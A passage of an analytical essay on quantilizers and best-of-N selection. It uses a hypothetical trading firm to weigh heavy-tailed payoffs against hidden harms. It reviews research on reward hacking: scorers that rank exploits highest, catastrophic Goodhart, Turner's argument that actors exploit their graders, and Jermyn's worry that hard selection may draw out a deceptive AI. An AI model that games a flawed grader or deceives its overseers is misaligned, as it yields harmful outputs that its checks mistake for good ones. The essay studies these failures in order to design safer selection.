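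*Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) used new data on US venture capital deals and found that 85 percent of founders get nothing for their equity, while the top 2 percent capture 80 percent of the value. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) compared the money that patents earn with the number of times later patents cite them.

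| Field | Tail index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, financial returns | about 0.7 | Silverberg and Verspagen |
| Venture capital returns, by size of fund | 0.7 to 1.3 | Reaction Wheel |
| Startup founders' payoffs | 1.03 | Azevedo and colleagues |
| Drug development, 1970s and 1980s | 1.2 and 1.4 | Reaction Wheel |
| Profitable early-stage investments | 1.3 | Othman |
| Films with stars, and without | 1.7 and 2.3 | Reaction Wheel |
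| Patents, citations | 3 to 5 | Silverberg and Verspagen |

The two patent rows show that the tail index depends on the measure of value. A firm that ranked inventions by citations would see a much lighter tail than one that ranked them by income.

Some researchers doubt that these payoffs follow a Pareto distribution. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve and extremes eventually become rarer than under any Pareto distribution. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997) found that a lognormal best fit the values of German patents. Othman rejected the lognormal for startups because the best investment in the data returned more than 100 times the stake, which the fitted lognormal made virtually impossible.

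### What a random pick gives up

Suppose for now that scores predict payoffs exactly, leaving aside scores that a strategy can game. Under a Pareto distribution, the top fraction q of outputs has an average payoff of

α/(α − 1) × u × q^(−1/α).

With α = 2 and a minimum payoff of $1 million, a random pick from the top 10 percent earns $6.3 million on average. The best of 1,000 draws earns about $56 million, so the random pick keeps 11 percent of it. The same comparison for other distributions gives:

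| Distribution of payoffs | Kept by a random pick from the top 10% | Kept by a random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from zero to a maximum | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Normal, counting only the gain over the average | 54% | 82% |
| Exponential | 44% | 75% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 24% | 51% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 11% | 36% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 5% | 24% |
| Pareto, α = 1.3 | 3% | 19% |

In every row, moving from best-of-1,000 to the top 10 percent cuts the amplification factor from 1,000 to 10, and with it the firm's worst-case chance of a harmful choice from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The lost profit depends on how payoffs are distributed. A firm loses 5 percent of its profit if payoffs are uniform and 97 percent if its strategies resemble early-stage startups.

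A few enormous payoffs pull up the Pareto averages, but comparing medians gives much the same result. With α = 1.5, the median payoff of a random pick from the top 10 percent is about 6 percent of the median payoff from best-of-1,000.

The choice between Pareto and lognormal also doesn't matter much at this batch size. If payoffs are lognormal and a strategy one standard deviation better earns 7.4 times as much, a random pick from the top 10 percent earns about 6 percent of the best-of-1,000 payoff, close to the Pareto figure for α = 1.5. The two models differ mainly when q is extremely small.

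The loss comes from the width of the slice, not from picking at random. When α is 1.5 or 2, a random pick from the top 0.1 percent of everything the model could write has the same amplification factor as best-of-1,000, and its average payoff is about 12 percent higher.

### The best slice when harm has a price

If the firm can put a price on hidden cost, it can look for the q that gives the best balance. Suppose it knows only that the cost is never negative and averages k under the generator. Carey's guarantee for a quantilizer, with no hidden gains to lose, is then the average payoff of the slice minus k/q. For Pareto payoffs this comes to

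G(q) = α/(α − 1) × u × q^(−1/α) − k/q.

A smaller q increases both terms. The best q is the point at which a slightly narrower slice would add as much hidden cost as payoff. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives

k/q² = u/(α − 1) × q^(−1/α − 1),

and solving for q gives

q* = [k(α − 1)/u]^(α/(α − 1)).

If the formula gives a value above 1, the firm should imitate its past practice. For α = 2, this happens when the average hidden cost exceeds the smallest payoff.

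For an exponential payoff with mean m, the top fraction q averages m × (1 + ln(1/q)), and the same calculation gives q* = k/m.

With $1 billion in damage from each harmful strategy, as before, k is $10,000. If u, or m in the exponential case, is $1 million, the ratio of hidden cost to payoff is 0.01, and the best choices are:

| Payoff | Best q | Average payoff | Worst-case hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
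| Exponential | 0.01 | $5.6 million | $1 million |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.003 | $10.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.0001 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.0000001 | $120 billion | $80 billion |

The best q falls very quickly as the tail gets heavier. With α = 2, the firm should accept an amplification factor of 10,000, ten times that of the argmax filter it was worried about. For Pareto payoffs, the worst-case hidden cost at the best q is always 1/α of the average payoff, so a heavier tail (a smaller α) also justifies accepting a worst-case cost that is a larger share of the payoff.

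The last row cannot describe the trading firm because it assumes that the whole hidden cost could fall on a single strategy rarer than 1 in 8 million, which would have to do at least $80 billion in damage. If no strategy does more than $1 billion, the worst case stops getting worse once q reaches 1 in 100,000, because the firm is already choosing a harmful strategy every time. With α = 1.5, the average payoff at that q is about $6.5 billion. A firm that treats a crash as a $1 billion expense would therefore profit on average even if every selection caused one, and narrowing the slice further would bring in more money at no extra cost.

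A firm's choice of q also depends on how much of the damage it bears. If it bears only a tenth and the rest falls on other people in the market, it will choose q as if k were a tenth as large. This makes its slice 10 times narrower with exponential payoffs. With Pareto payoffs, the slice is 32 times narrower at α = 3, 100 times at α = 2 and 1,000 times at α = 1.5. Making firms liable for the damage they cause therefore matters most in convex domains.

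### Payoffs that grow "faster than hyperbolically"

Carey considered whether the best q could be zero, which would mean plain optimization. With any hidden cost, the term k/q grows without limit as q shrinks, so for zero to be best, payoff would have to grow "faster than hyperbolically", meaning faster than 1/q. Carey pointed out that this would require an infinite average payoff under the generator, and set the case aside as pathological.

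The Pareto formula also gives a positive q* whenever α is above 1, because payoff then grows as q^(−1/α), which is slower than 1/q. But at α = 1.03, the tail index for startup founders, the same cost ratio of 0.01 gives a q* of about 10^(−121). No firm could draw enough candidates to use a slice that small, so in practice following the formula means picking the best candidate the firm can find.

If α is 1 or less, the average payoff is infinite for every q, even q = 1, which amounts to imitation, so the firm can't choose a slice by comparing averages. Silverberg and Verspagen's estimate of 0.7 for patent income falls in this range, and they warn that the average may not exist. Carey's pathological case may therefore describe some real data reasonably well, at least over the observed range.

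Real payoffs have a ceiling, however, because no company can be worth more than the world economy. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) makes this point about venture returns, whose observed maximum has ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the stake. The paper fits a distribution with a tail index of 1.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake, under which about 1 investment in 4,250 would reach 1,000 times the stake. If returns are capped there, every candidate in the top 1 in 4,250 pays the same, so selecting a narrower slice adds risk without increasing the payoff.

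That gives the firm a limit on how far to narrow the slice, but the limit is only as certain as the ceiling on returns. If returns stopped at 50 times the stake, the limit would be about 1 in 180. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, mention an early investment in Uber that returned roughly 5,000 times the stake. A ceiling that high would move the limit to about 1 in 23,000.

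### Harm that the firm may not trade

Some harms have no acceptable price. A regulator might tolerate a given probability of a market crash but refuse to let a firm buy more risk with more profit. The firm then has a risk budget ε, the highest probability of a harmful choice that it may run. The quantilizer's bound turns this into a floor under q:

q ≥ p(H)/ε,

where p(H) is the generator's own rate of harm. With p(H) at 1 in 100,000 and a budget of 0.1 percent per selection, q cannot go below 1 percent.

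This floor also limits the average payoff. With exponential payoffs, the budget doesn't lower it, because the firm would have chosen a q of 1 percent anyway. With α = 3, the budget lowers the average payoff from $10.6 million to $7 million, and with α = 2, from $200 million to $20 million.

Under a Pareto distribution, multiplying the average payoff by m requires multiplying the worst-case risk by m^α. Doubling the payoff takes eight times the risk at α = 3, four times at α = 2 and 2.8 times at α = 1.5. The same proportional increase in risk therefore raises the average payoff most in the fields with the heaviest tails, so the pressure to relax a budget will be strongest there.

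A limit on risk for the whole year is much stricter. If the firm makes 250 selections a year and accepts a total risk of at most 1 percent, each selection can carry at most a 0.004 percent risk, so q cannot go below 25 percent. With α = 2, a random pick from the top quarter earns only twice as much as an average strategy.

The firm can also raise the ceiling by examining more of its generator's output. A clean sample of 30,000 strategies supports a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000, so the budget of 0.1 percent per selection requires a q of 10 percent. A clean sample of 300,000 would let the firm use a q of 1 percent within the same budget. With α = 2, that would raise the average payoff from $6.3 million to $20 million. Convex payoffs thus increase both the profit gained from a safety audit and the profit lost to caution.

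### Jermyn's objection

Power and danger both rise as q falls, which the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn sees as a basic limit of the design. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), he imagines a language model that has learned to imitate people and is prompted with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single draw from the model is about as safe and capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare under the base distribution. Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes both kinds of rare output more likely.

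Jermyn also worries about what those rare outputs contain. The model might write as a biologist more capable than any now alive, whose inventions could have harmful side effects, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist. A narrower slice makes the system more likely to return something from one of these unfamiliar sources.

The last part of the objection is that sampling is an inefficient use of compute. Drawing 1,000 samples provides only about 10 bits of selection, and Jermyn suspects that a developer would get more from training a bigger model for longer.

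One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate anyone, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task does not require much filtering. Nobody, the commenter said, had proposed them as a way to make generative models safer. The commenter considered unsafe training data a more serious problem than the trade-off between safety and filtering. They also took the amount of sampling required seriously, but suggested that developers might avoid it by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

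Another commenter said that the guarantee disappears if hidden harm has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed, doubting that useful limits exist. Taylor's bound needs only the average harm to be finite, not a limit on each output. But harm can be heavy-tailed too, and if the harm from rare outputs has a tail index of 1 or less, k is infinite and no choice of q guarantees anything.

A third reply proposed moving the base distribution instead of narrowing the slice selected from it. The model would learn from its own better outputs, gradually raising the standard for a "pretty good" biologist. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the post behind this reply, favors a target set at a percentile of past rewards, which rises as the model improves. Jermyn thought gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but found it plausible that a continuous path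 leads from an ordinary person to a dangerous model.

Jermyn is right about the worst case, since q alone determines both how far into the upper tail selection reaches and how much it can amplify harm. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. With uniform payoffs, a q of 10 percent captures nearly all the benefit of selection for a tenfold increase in worst-case risk, which is the light filtering the first commenter had in mind. With α = 1.5, the same increase in risk captures only 5 percent of the best-of-1,000 payoff. Jermyn's objection is therefore much stronger in convex domains, where people have the most reason to select hard. The argument about the number of samples required is weaker, because best-of-N needs just as many and people use it anyway.

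### Pressure from a less cautious rival

Suppose the firm picks from the top 10 percent and a rival with the same model picks from the top 0.1 percent. The rival's worst-case risk is 100 times as high. Its average payoff is only 5 percent higher if payoffs are uniform, but 2.4 times as high if they are exponential, 10 times as high for α = 2 and 22 times as high for α = 1.5.

In a contest with one winner, the cautious firm does badly under any distribution, because only the ranking counts. To win, its strategy must also come from the top 0.1 percent, which happens 1 time in 100, and then rank above the rival's, which happens half the time. The firm therefore wins about 1 contest in 200.

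The rival's extra risk may stay invisible for years. Even in the worst case, where every harmful strategy scores at the top, the rival chooses a harmful one in 1 percent of selections. If it selects one strategy a month, it will run for more than eight years on average before the first disaster. Until then, investors comparing the two firms will see that the rival earns ten or twenty times as much and has a clean record. The eventual damage may fall mostly on others.

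Venture investors already judge each other in a similar way. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) warns that an investor who misses the best early deal will eventually fall behind one who blindly backs every credible deal. An investor gains nothing in that comparison by avoiding harm to third parties.

A common floor under q would remove the firm's disadvantage. If both firms had to pick from the top 10 percent, each would win half the contests. The floor would be hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot tell from a deployed strategy how many others the firm discarded to find it. The inspector would need complete records of every batch, including those the firm drew but did not use.

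### When any candidate above a threshold will do

The firm can avoid this trade-off if payoff stops rising at a known point. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only one correct proof, and a second, much more elegant one adds little. Suppose a client pays the trading firm a fixed fee for any strategy that earns at least $5 million. With α = 2 and a minimum payoff of $1 million, 4 percent of the model's strategies qualify. If the firm picks at random among them, the amplification factor is 25 and the firm earns exactly as much as it would with an argmax filter over 1,000 draws.

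Instead of drawing a batch, the firm can draw strategies one at a time and stop at the first that qualifies, as in Simon's generate-and-test scheme. Each qualifying strategy is then 25 times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw from the generator. These are the same probabilities that a quantilizer gives with q at 4 percent.

The threshold protects less when fewer candidates qualify, because a high threshold is also a way of selecting hard. If the fee required a strategy that earned $50 million, only 1 in 2,500 candidates would qualify, and the amplification factor would be 2,500, which is worse than for best-of-1,000.

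A fixed threshold can also become more selective without anyone changing it. If a weak market halves every strategy's payoff, the share that earns $5 million falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, and the amplification factor rises from 25 to 100. The firm can prevent this by also setting a minimum for q. It would check what share of a large batch of strategies qualifies, and trade on none of them if the share were too small.

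Another possible compromise, picking at random among candidates whose scores are within 10 percent of the highest, works when many candidates are nearly tied. But with a Pareto payoff and α = 2, the second-best strategy comes within 10 percent of the best only 19 percent of the time. In the other 81 percent of cases, the rule is an argmax filter because there is only one candidate to choose from.

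### When scores predict payoff weakly

Suppose scores and payoffs both follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.2. The best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but its payoff averages only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. The payoff of a random pick from the top 10 percent of scores averages 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

The random pick keeps 54 percent of the gain, as it did with perfect scores, because a weak correlation shrinks both gains by the same factor. With smaller gains, the firm gives up less return by picking at random. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, it gives up only 0.3 points to cut its worst-case risk by a factor of 100.

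Weak scores narrow the gap between top-quantile selection and argmax even more when payoffs are convex. In the lognormal example, a strategy one standard deviation better earns 7.4 times as much. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the logarithm of payoff, a strategy that scores one standard deviation higher earns only about 1.5 times as much on average. Expected payoff is then much less convex as a function of score, so a random pick from the top 10 percent keeps about 55 percent of the best-of-1,000 payoff, compared with 6 percent when scores are perfect.

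This is probably the best argument for a wide slice in fields such as early-stage investing, where the largest payoffs are hard to foresee. It weakens as prediction improves. At a correlation of 0.5, the random pick keeps only about 23 percent, so a firm that invests in a better scorer also gives up more by picking at random. And a score that predicts profit badly may still rank harmful strategies first.

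### Spreading the bets

The remaining suggestion is to make many picks instead of one. The firm could trade on 100 different strategies from the top 10 percent of its batch of 1,000. That is the entire top 10 percent, so it must include the best strategy.

Startup investors disagree about whether holding many companies pays off. Reaction Wheel quotes Dave McClure, who recommends holding at least 50 to 100 because only 1 or 2 percent become hugely valuable, and Peter Thiel, who suspects that anyone holding 100 has not thought hard enough about them. In Othman's simulations, an index fund that put equal amounts into all 1,808 investments beat about two-thirds of the funds that picked ten at random, before fees. Most small funds missed the few investments that brought most of the return. Othman's earlier report found that fewer than 10 percent of simulated investors beat such an index, even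 with some skill in picking.

Koh and Othman found the same pattern in 10,665 actual portfolios. Each additional company was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the median annual return and 0.07 points in the mean. Almost 90 percent of investors with 90 or more companies were in profit, at least on paper, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer. Portfolio size explained only about a fifth of the variation between the groups they compared, and they acknowledge that better investors may make more investments.

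For the trading firm, however, deploying many strategies brings back the risk. Each pick from the top 10 percent is harmful with a probability of at most 10 in 100,000, so 100 picks include at most 0.01 harmful strategies on average. Best-of-1,000 has the same worst-case figure, because a batch of 1,000 contains 0.01 harmful strategies on average, and if those score highest, the firm deploys them whether it takes the top strategy, the top 100 or the whole batch.

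Whether the portfolio is still worthwhile depends on how much capital the firm has. With α = 2, running all 100 strategies at full size earns $632 million on average, compared with $56 million from the best strategy alone, for the same expected number of harmful picks, but it takes 100 times the capital. If the firm has to divide a fixed sum among the strategies, and profit is proportional to the stake, it earns $6.3 million on average, exactly the average for a single random pick. Its results vary less from year to year, but it does not recover the extreme payoff.

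Dividing the money may also reduce the harm. If damage is proportional to the stake, a harmful strategy with a hundredth of the capital does a hundredth of the damage, and the expected total damage is the same as for one pick from the top 10 percent. If damage does not depend on the stake, as when a faulty program disables an exchange, the firm bears the full risk of best-of-1,000 but gets only 11 percent of its payoff.

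The firm could instead run the 100 strategies on a small scale for a few months, then put all its capital into the most profitable one. Drug companies do something similar when they test many compounds before paying for a large trial of one. This approach can recover most of the extreme payoff, but picking the most profitable strategy is an argmax filter again, and it can raise the amplification factor back to 1,000. A trial makes the firm safer only if the harm shows up at small scale. A strategy that crashes the market through the size of its orders would look harmless in the trial, and if it was also the most profitable, the firm would choose it.

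## When the highest scores are mistaken

The payoff calculations for thin slices mostly relied on the assumption that a strategy with a high score also has a high true value. Choosing the highest score weakens that assumption, because a score is the true value plus an error, and a strategy can reach the top through either. Suppose value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The best of 1,000 scores then averages 4.6, of which 2.3 is value and 2.3 is error. A strategy picked at random has an average error of zero, so the whole overestimate comes from choosing the highest score.

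Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. This can happen without any bidder wanting a bad estimate. Wahi makes the same point about language models, where keeping the outputs with high scores is enough to concentrate the scorer's mistakes, even if no part of the system represents those mistakes.

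In the normal example the firm still does well, because the strategy it picks has a true value of 2.3, far better than the zero of a random strategy, and a larger batch would raise that value further. Rare, large errors are more dangerous.

### A scorer with one rare flaw

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer. These candidates outrank all the others but have a true value of −5. The other candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the scorer ranks them perfectly.

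If the firm picks at random from the top 10 percent, 1 percent of its picks are exploits. The other 99 percent have an average value of 1.76, so the overall average is about 1.7. If the firm takes the best of 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the batch contains an exploit, in which case the filter always returns one. In the other 37 percent of cases, the winner has an average value of 3.24. The overall average is about −2, which is much worse than not selecting at all.

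| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Random pick from top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Random pick from top 2% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Random pick from top 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Random pick from top 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |
| Best of 50 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Best of 500 | 39% | −0.1 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

The average true value of best-of-N peaks at around 50 draws and falls below that of a random draw before N reaches 500. The winning score never falls, so a firm that watched only scores would think each increase in N had helped. A general accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, since the scorer is wrong about only 1 candidate in 1,000.

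Picking at random from the top-scoring outputs gives no protection when exploits fill that whole group. A random pick from the top 0.1 percent does even worse than best-of-1,000, because everything in the top 0.1 percent is an exploit, while a batch of 1,000 sometimes contains none.

### Errors with heavier tails than value

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) works out when large errors account for the highest scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The paper models a candidate's score as its true value V plus an independent error X, and examines the average V among candidates that score at least t. A quantilizer also samples from candidates above a cutoff, so raising t is equivalent to narrowing the top fraction it samples from.

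Whether the highest scores are mistaken depends on how quickly large draws become rare. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 100 of the draws above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. An extreme value or an extreme error is therefore very unlikely, and most very high scores combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error. Under a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, 64 percent of the draws above 4 are also above 5, so a very high score usually combines one very large component with an ordinary one. If errors have the heavier tail, the large component is nearly always the error.

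Thomas and Kwa proved two results:

- Suppose X is subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If V has a finite average and its tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, then the average of V among candidates scoring at least t approaches the average of V among all candidates as t grows.
- Suppose instead that the probability of X exceeding t + 1, given that it exceeds t, shrinks to zero. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, then the average of V among candidates scoring at least t grows without limit.

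The first result describes a failure called catastrophic Goodhart. Mild selection can raise true value, but very hard selection selects only for error, leaving the firm no better off than with a random draw. In the second case, the firm can select as hard as it likes without this happening.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the first result to training that penalizes KL divergence from the original model. If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. Best-of-N cannot do this, because it makes no output more than N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected winning score grows no faster than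 a power of log N. This bound limits how inflated the winning score can become, but the inflation could still be entirely error.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used one model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for inputs that Starling would overrate, but found only modest scores on text that the chat model would almost never write. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may differ. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about flaws rarer than about 1 in 16,000.

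### Thin slices in a convex domain

Convex payoffs give the firm a reason to use only a thin slice of the highest-scoring strategies, but heavy-tailed errors can remove that reason. Suppose the scorer predicts the profit of 99 percent of strategies exactly, and those profits follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 and a minimum of $1 million. The other 1 percent fit only chance patterns in the historical data and would earn nothing. Their predicted profits follow a Pareto distribution with the same minimum but a tail index of 1.5, so these strategies make up a larger share as predicted profit rises.

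| Slice | Average profit if every prediction were right | Share of picks that earn nothing | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | $3.2 million | 3% | $3.2 million |
| Top 1% | $7.0 million | 10% | $6.5 million |
| Top 0.1% | $15 million | 27% | $12 million |
| Top 0.01% | $32 million | 62% | $17 million |
| Top 0.001% | $70 million | 92% | $13 million |
| Top 0.0001% | $150 million | 99% | $6.8 million |

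The mistakes cost the firm little as long as the slice is no narrower than the top 1 percent. Once the slice is narrower than the top 0.01 percent, narrowing it further lowers actual profit while predicted profit keeps rising. A firm that assumed its scores were accurate when calculating the best slice could therefore choose one that is far too narrow, which would raise its worst-case risk and lower its profit.

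The result depends on the gap between the two tail indices. If real profits also had a tail index of 1.5, worthless strategies would make up 1 percent of every slice, however thin. If real profits had a tail index of 2, worthless strategies would still dominate the thinnest slices, but average profit would keep rising because the few real winners would earn enough to make up for them. In general, the average falls only when the indices differ by more than 1, which matches the condition in Thomas and Kwa's first theorem.

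Fields with very heavy-tailed payoffs, such as early-stage investing, are therefore fairly well protected against mistaken scores lowering average profit, but not against hidden harms. A firm could earn more and more on average while nearly every strategy it chose was a mistake, and some of those mistakes could harm other people.

### When errors depend on true value

Thomas and Kwa show that when error and value are independent, selection can never do worse on average than a random draw. Selection did much worse in the exploit example because all the errors belonged to bad candidates. Their proofs in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* include a similar case, where hard selection does worse than chance even though the scorer is right on average at every level of true value. The worst candidates in that case have the most variable errors, so a few of them get enormous scores.

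One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considered independence implausible in the cases that matter. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary circumstances, but it can fail completely elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal well, but not one written to manipulate the expert. Thomas and Kwa themselves expected ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to evaluate.

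Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyzed an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. The true value is never negative and averages 1, while the error has a Pareto tail. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the items scoring above it falls towards zero. In the far tail, the top fraction q of scores has an average true value of about q, so the top 1 in 10,000 averages about a ten-thousandth of the true value of a random draw.

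Even normally distributed errors can do this if bad candidates have more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a small batch usually returns a right answer and a very large one almost always returns a wrong answer. The change comes at roughly

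n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means are 1 point apart, n* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but only about 7 when they differ by 0.5. A firm would need to know the spread of its scorer's errors quite precisely to predict a safe batch size this way.

### Turner's argument about graders

Turner, who proved the retargetability results with Tadepalli, considers this a reason not to build such systems at all. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* describes a designer who wants an AI system to make diamonds. The designer trains one part, the actor, to propose plans, and another part, the grader, to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training works perfectly, the actor looks for whatever plan gets the highest grade. That plan is probably one the grader overrates, because the grader might mistakenly predict more diamonds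 than any plan could actually produce. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could find, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* replied that useful AI systems will have to plan, so researchers must find a safe way for them to plan. Turner accepted that systems will plan and objected only to making a grader's output what they optimize. Critics also said that the alternative, an agent that values diamonds itself, has a similar problem, since training could give it slightly wrong values. Turner answered that the two designs differ even when training succeeds. An agent that truly values diamonds makes diamonds, whereas a perfect actor with a grader that truly values them still produces plans that fool the grader.

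Another objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee the problem. A simple argmax search evaluates what would happen if the agent carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by this method. An agent that also evaluated the method would realize that searching every possible plan tends to return one its grader overrates, and it would search differently. This objection holds only if the agent cares about the real outcome, because an agent that wants high grades has no reason to avoid an overrated plan.

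The trading firm's filter optimizes a grader's output in the way Turner describes, and it cannot reflect on its method. However, the firm's generator does not search for plans that fool the scorer, and produces them only as often as imitation happens to. If the firm could pick the highest-scoring plan of everything its model might write, a single exploit anywhere in that range would be enough to defeat it. But a batch of 1,000 draws will usually not contain an exploit as rare as 1 in 100,000. Turner is right about which errors selection favors, but a bounded generator with a limited batch may not produce them.

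Some defenders of planning similarly argue that realistic planners compare two or three plans rather than all possible ones. A critic replied that this leaves open where those few plans come from. The firm's plans come from past practice, which is reassuring only if past practice contained few exploits.

### When true reward must peak and fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, examines how true reward changes as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's main theorem states that no other pattern is possible under best-of-N for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

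When a scorer has two separate flaws, the chance of choosing a good strategy can fall, rise and fall again as the number of draws increases. Suppose a strategy is good if its score lies between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and worthless otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring draw is good is 21 percent with one draw, 12 percent with 3, 60 percent with 500 and almost zero with 10,000.

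*Whether or Where?* proves a more careful version, stated in terms of a plot of candidates' average true value against their score rank. The curve for best-of-N can have no more turns than this plot, so it can peak and fall only if the plot turns downward somewhere. If the plot rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the highest scores, best-of-N must eventually get worse as N grows.

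Khalaf and colleagues also offer a tuning method, HedgeTune, which looks for the point where more selection stops raising the expected true reward. It requires a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true rewards. The method replaces each score with its rank and solves for the N at that point, or for the sharpness if selection is soft.

The first test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The setup made the score equal the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the score rose. When this flaw affected the top 5 percent of responses, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N at around 50 or more draws.

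In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones and trained small reward models on its preferences. In some runs, they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With some of the small models, the true score under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, and tuning found the peak. Other small models disagreed with the larger model so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

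HedgeTune can account only for errors in its sample. If 1 strategy in 1,000 is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 strategies contains none 37 percent of the time, and tuning would then recommend the largest batch available. The firm would also need to know the true value of every strategy in the sample, including any harm to the market, and it may not be able to learn this without trading on those strategies.

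### How common are bad tails?

*Whether or Where?* looked for downward turns in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers scoring in the top eighth were correct more often than average. All six exceptions came from the same programming test, and some were serious. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when picking from two programs and 6 points lower when picking from 32.

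One rule limited N whenever a labeled sample showed that the highest scores were unreliable. It raised accuracy by 9 points in the six bad combinations but by less than 1 point overall. An ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks answers was nearly as good at predicting where such limits would help. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, predicted this worse than chance.

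That last result is a warning for methods that rely on scores alone, because scores can't show whether a high score comes from real value or from error. One such method is *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and uses it to decide how strongly to favor the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* could not include a direct comparison with this method, which may do better than the simple spread.

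The data are encouraging for small batches but provide little evidence about large ones, because a flaw confined to the highest-scoring 1 in 1,000 outputs rarely affects the best of 32. A sample cannot show that selection stays safe for batches larger than the sample.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Another approach lowers the scores that are least likely to be reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score. Best-of-N then picked the answer with the highest adjusted score.

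They sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and one set of reasoning problems, BigBench-Hard. They trained the extra network only on GSM8K.

| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
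| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and helped on the other two tests. On those two, however, selecting for familiarity alone did better than any method that used the reward model. The reward model was apparently so unreliable there that we can learn little from these two tests about how well the penalty would repair a good scorer.

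Familiarity also works poorly as a criterion in a convex domain. A strategy that earns 50 times as much as usual is probably unusual in other ways, so a strong penalty would discard it along with the exploits. The firm would give up extreme payoffs for safety, as it does when it widens a quantilizer's slice.

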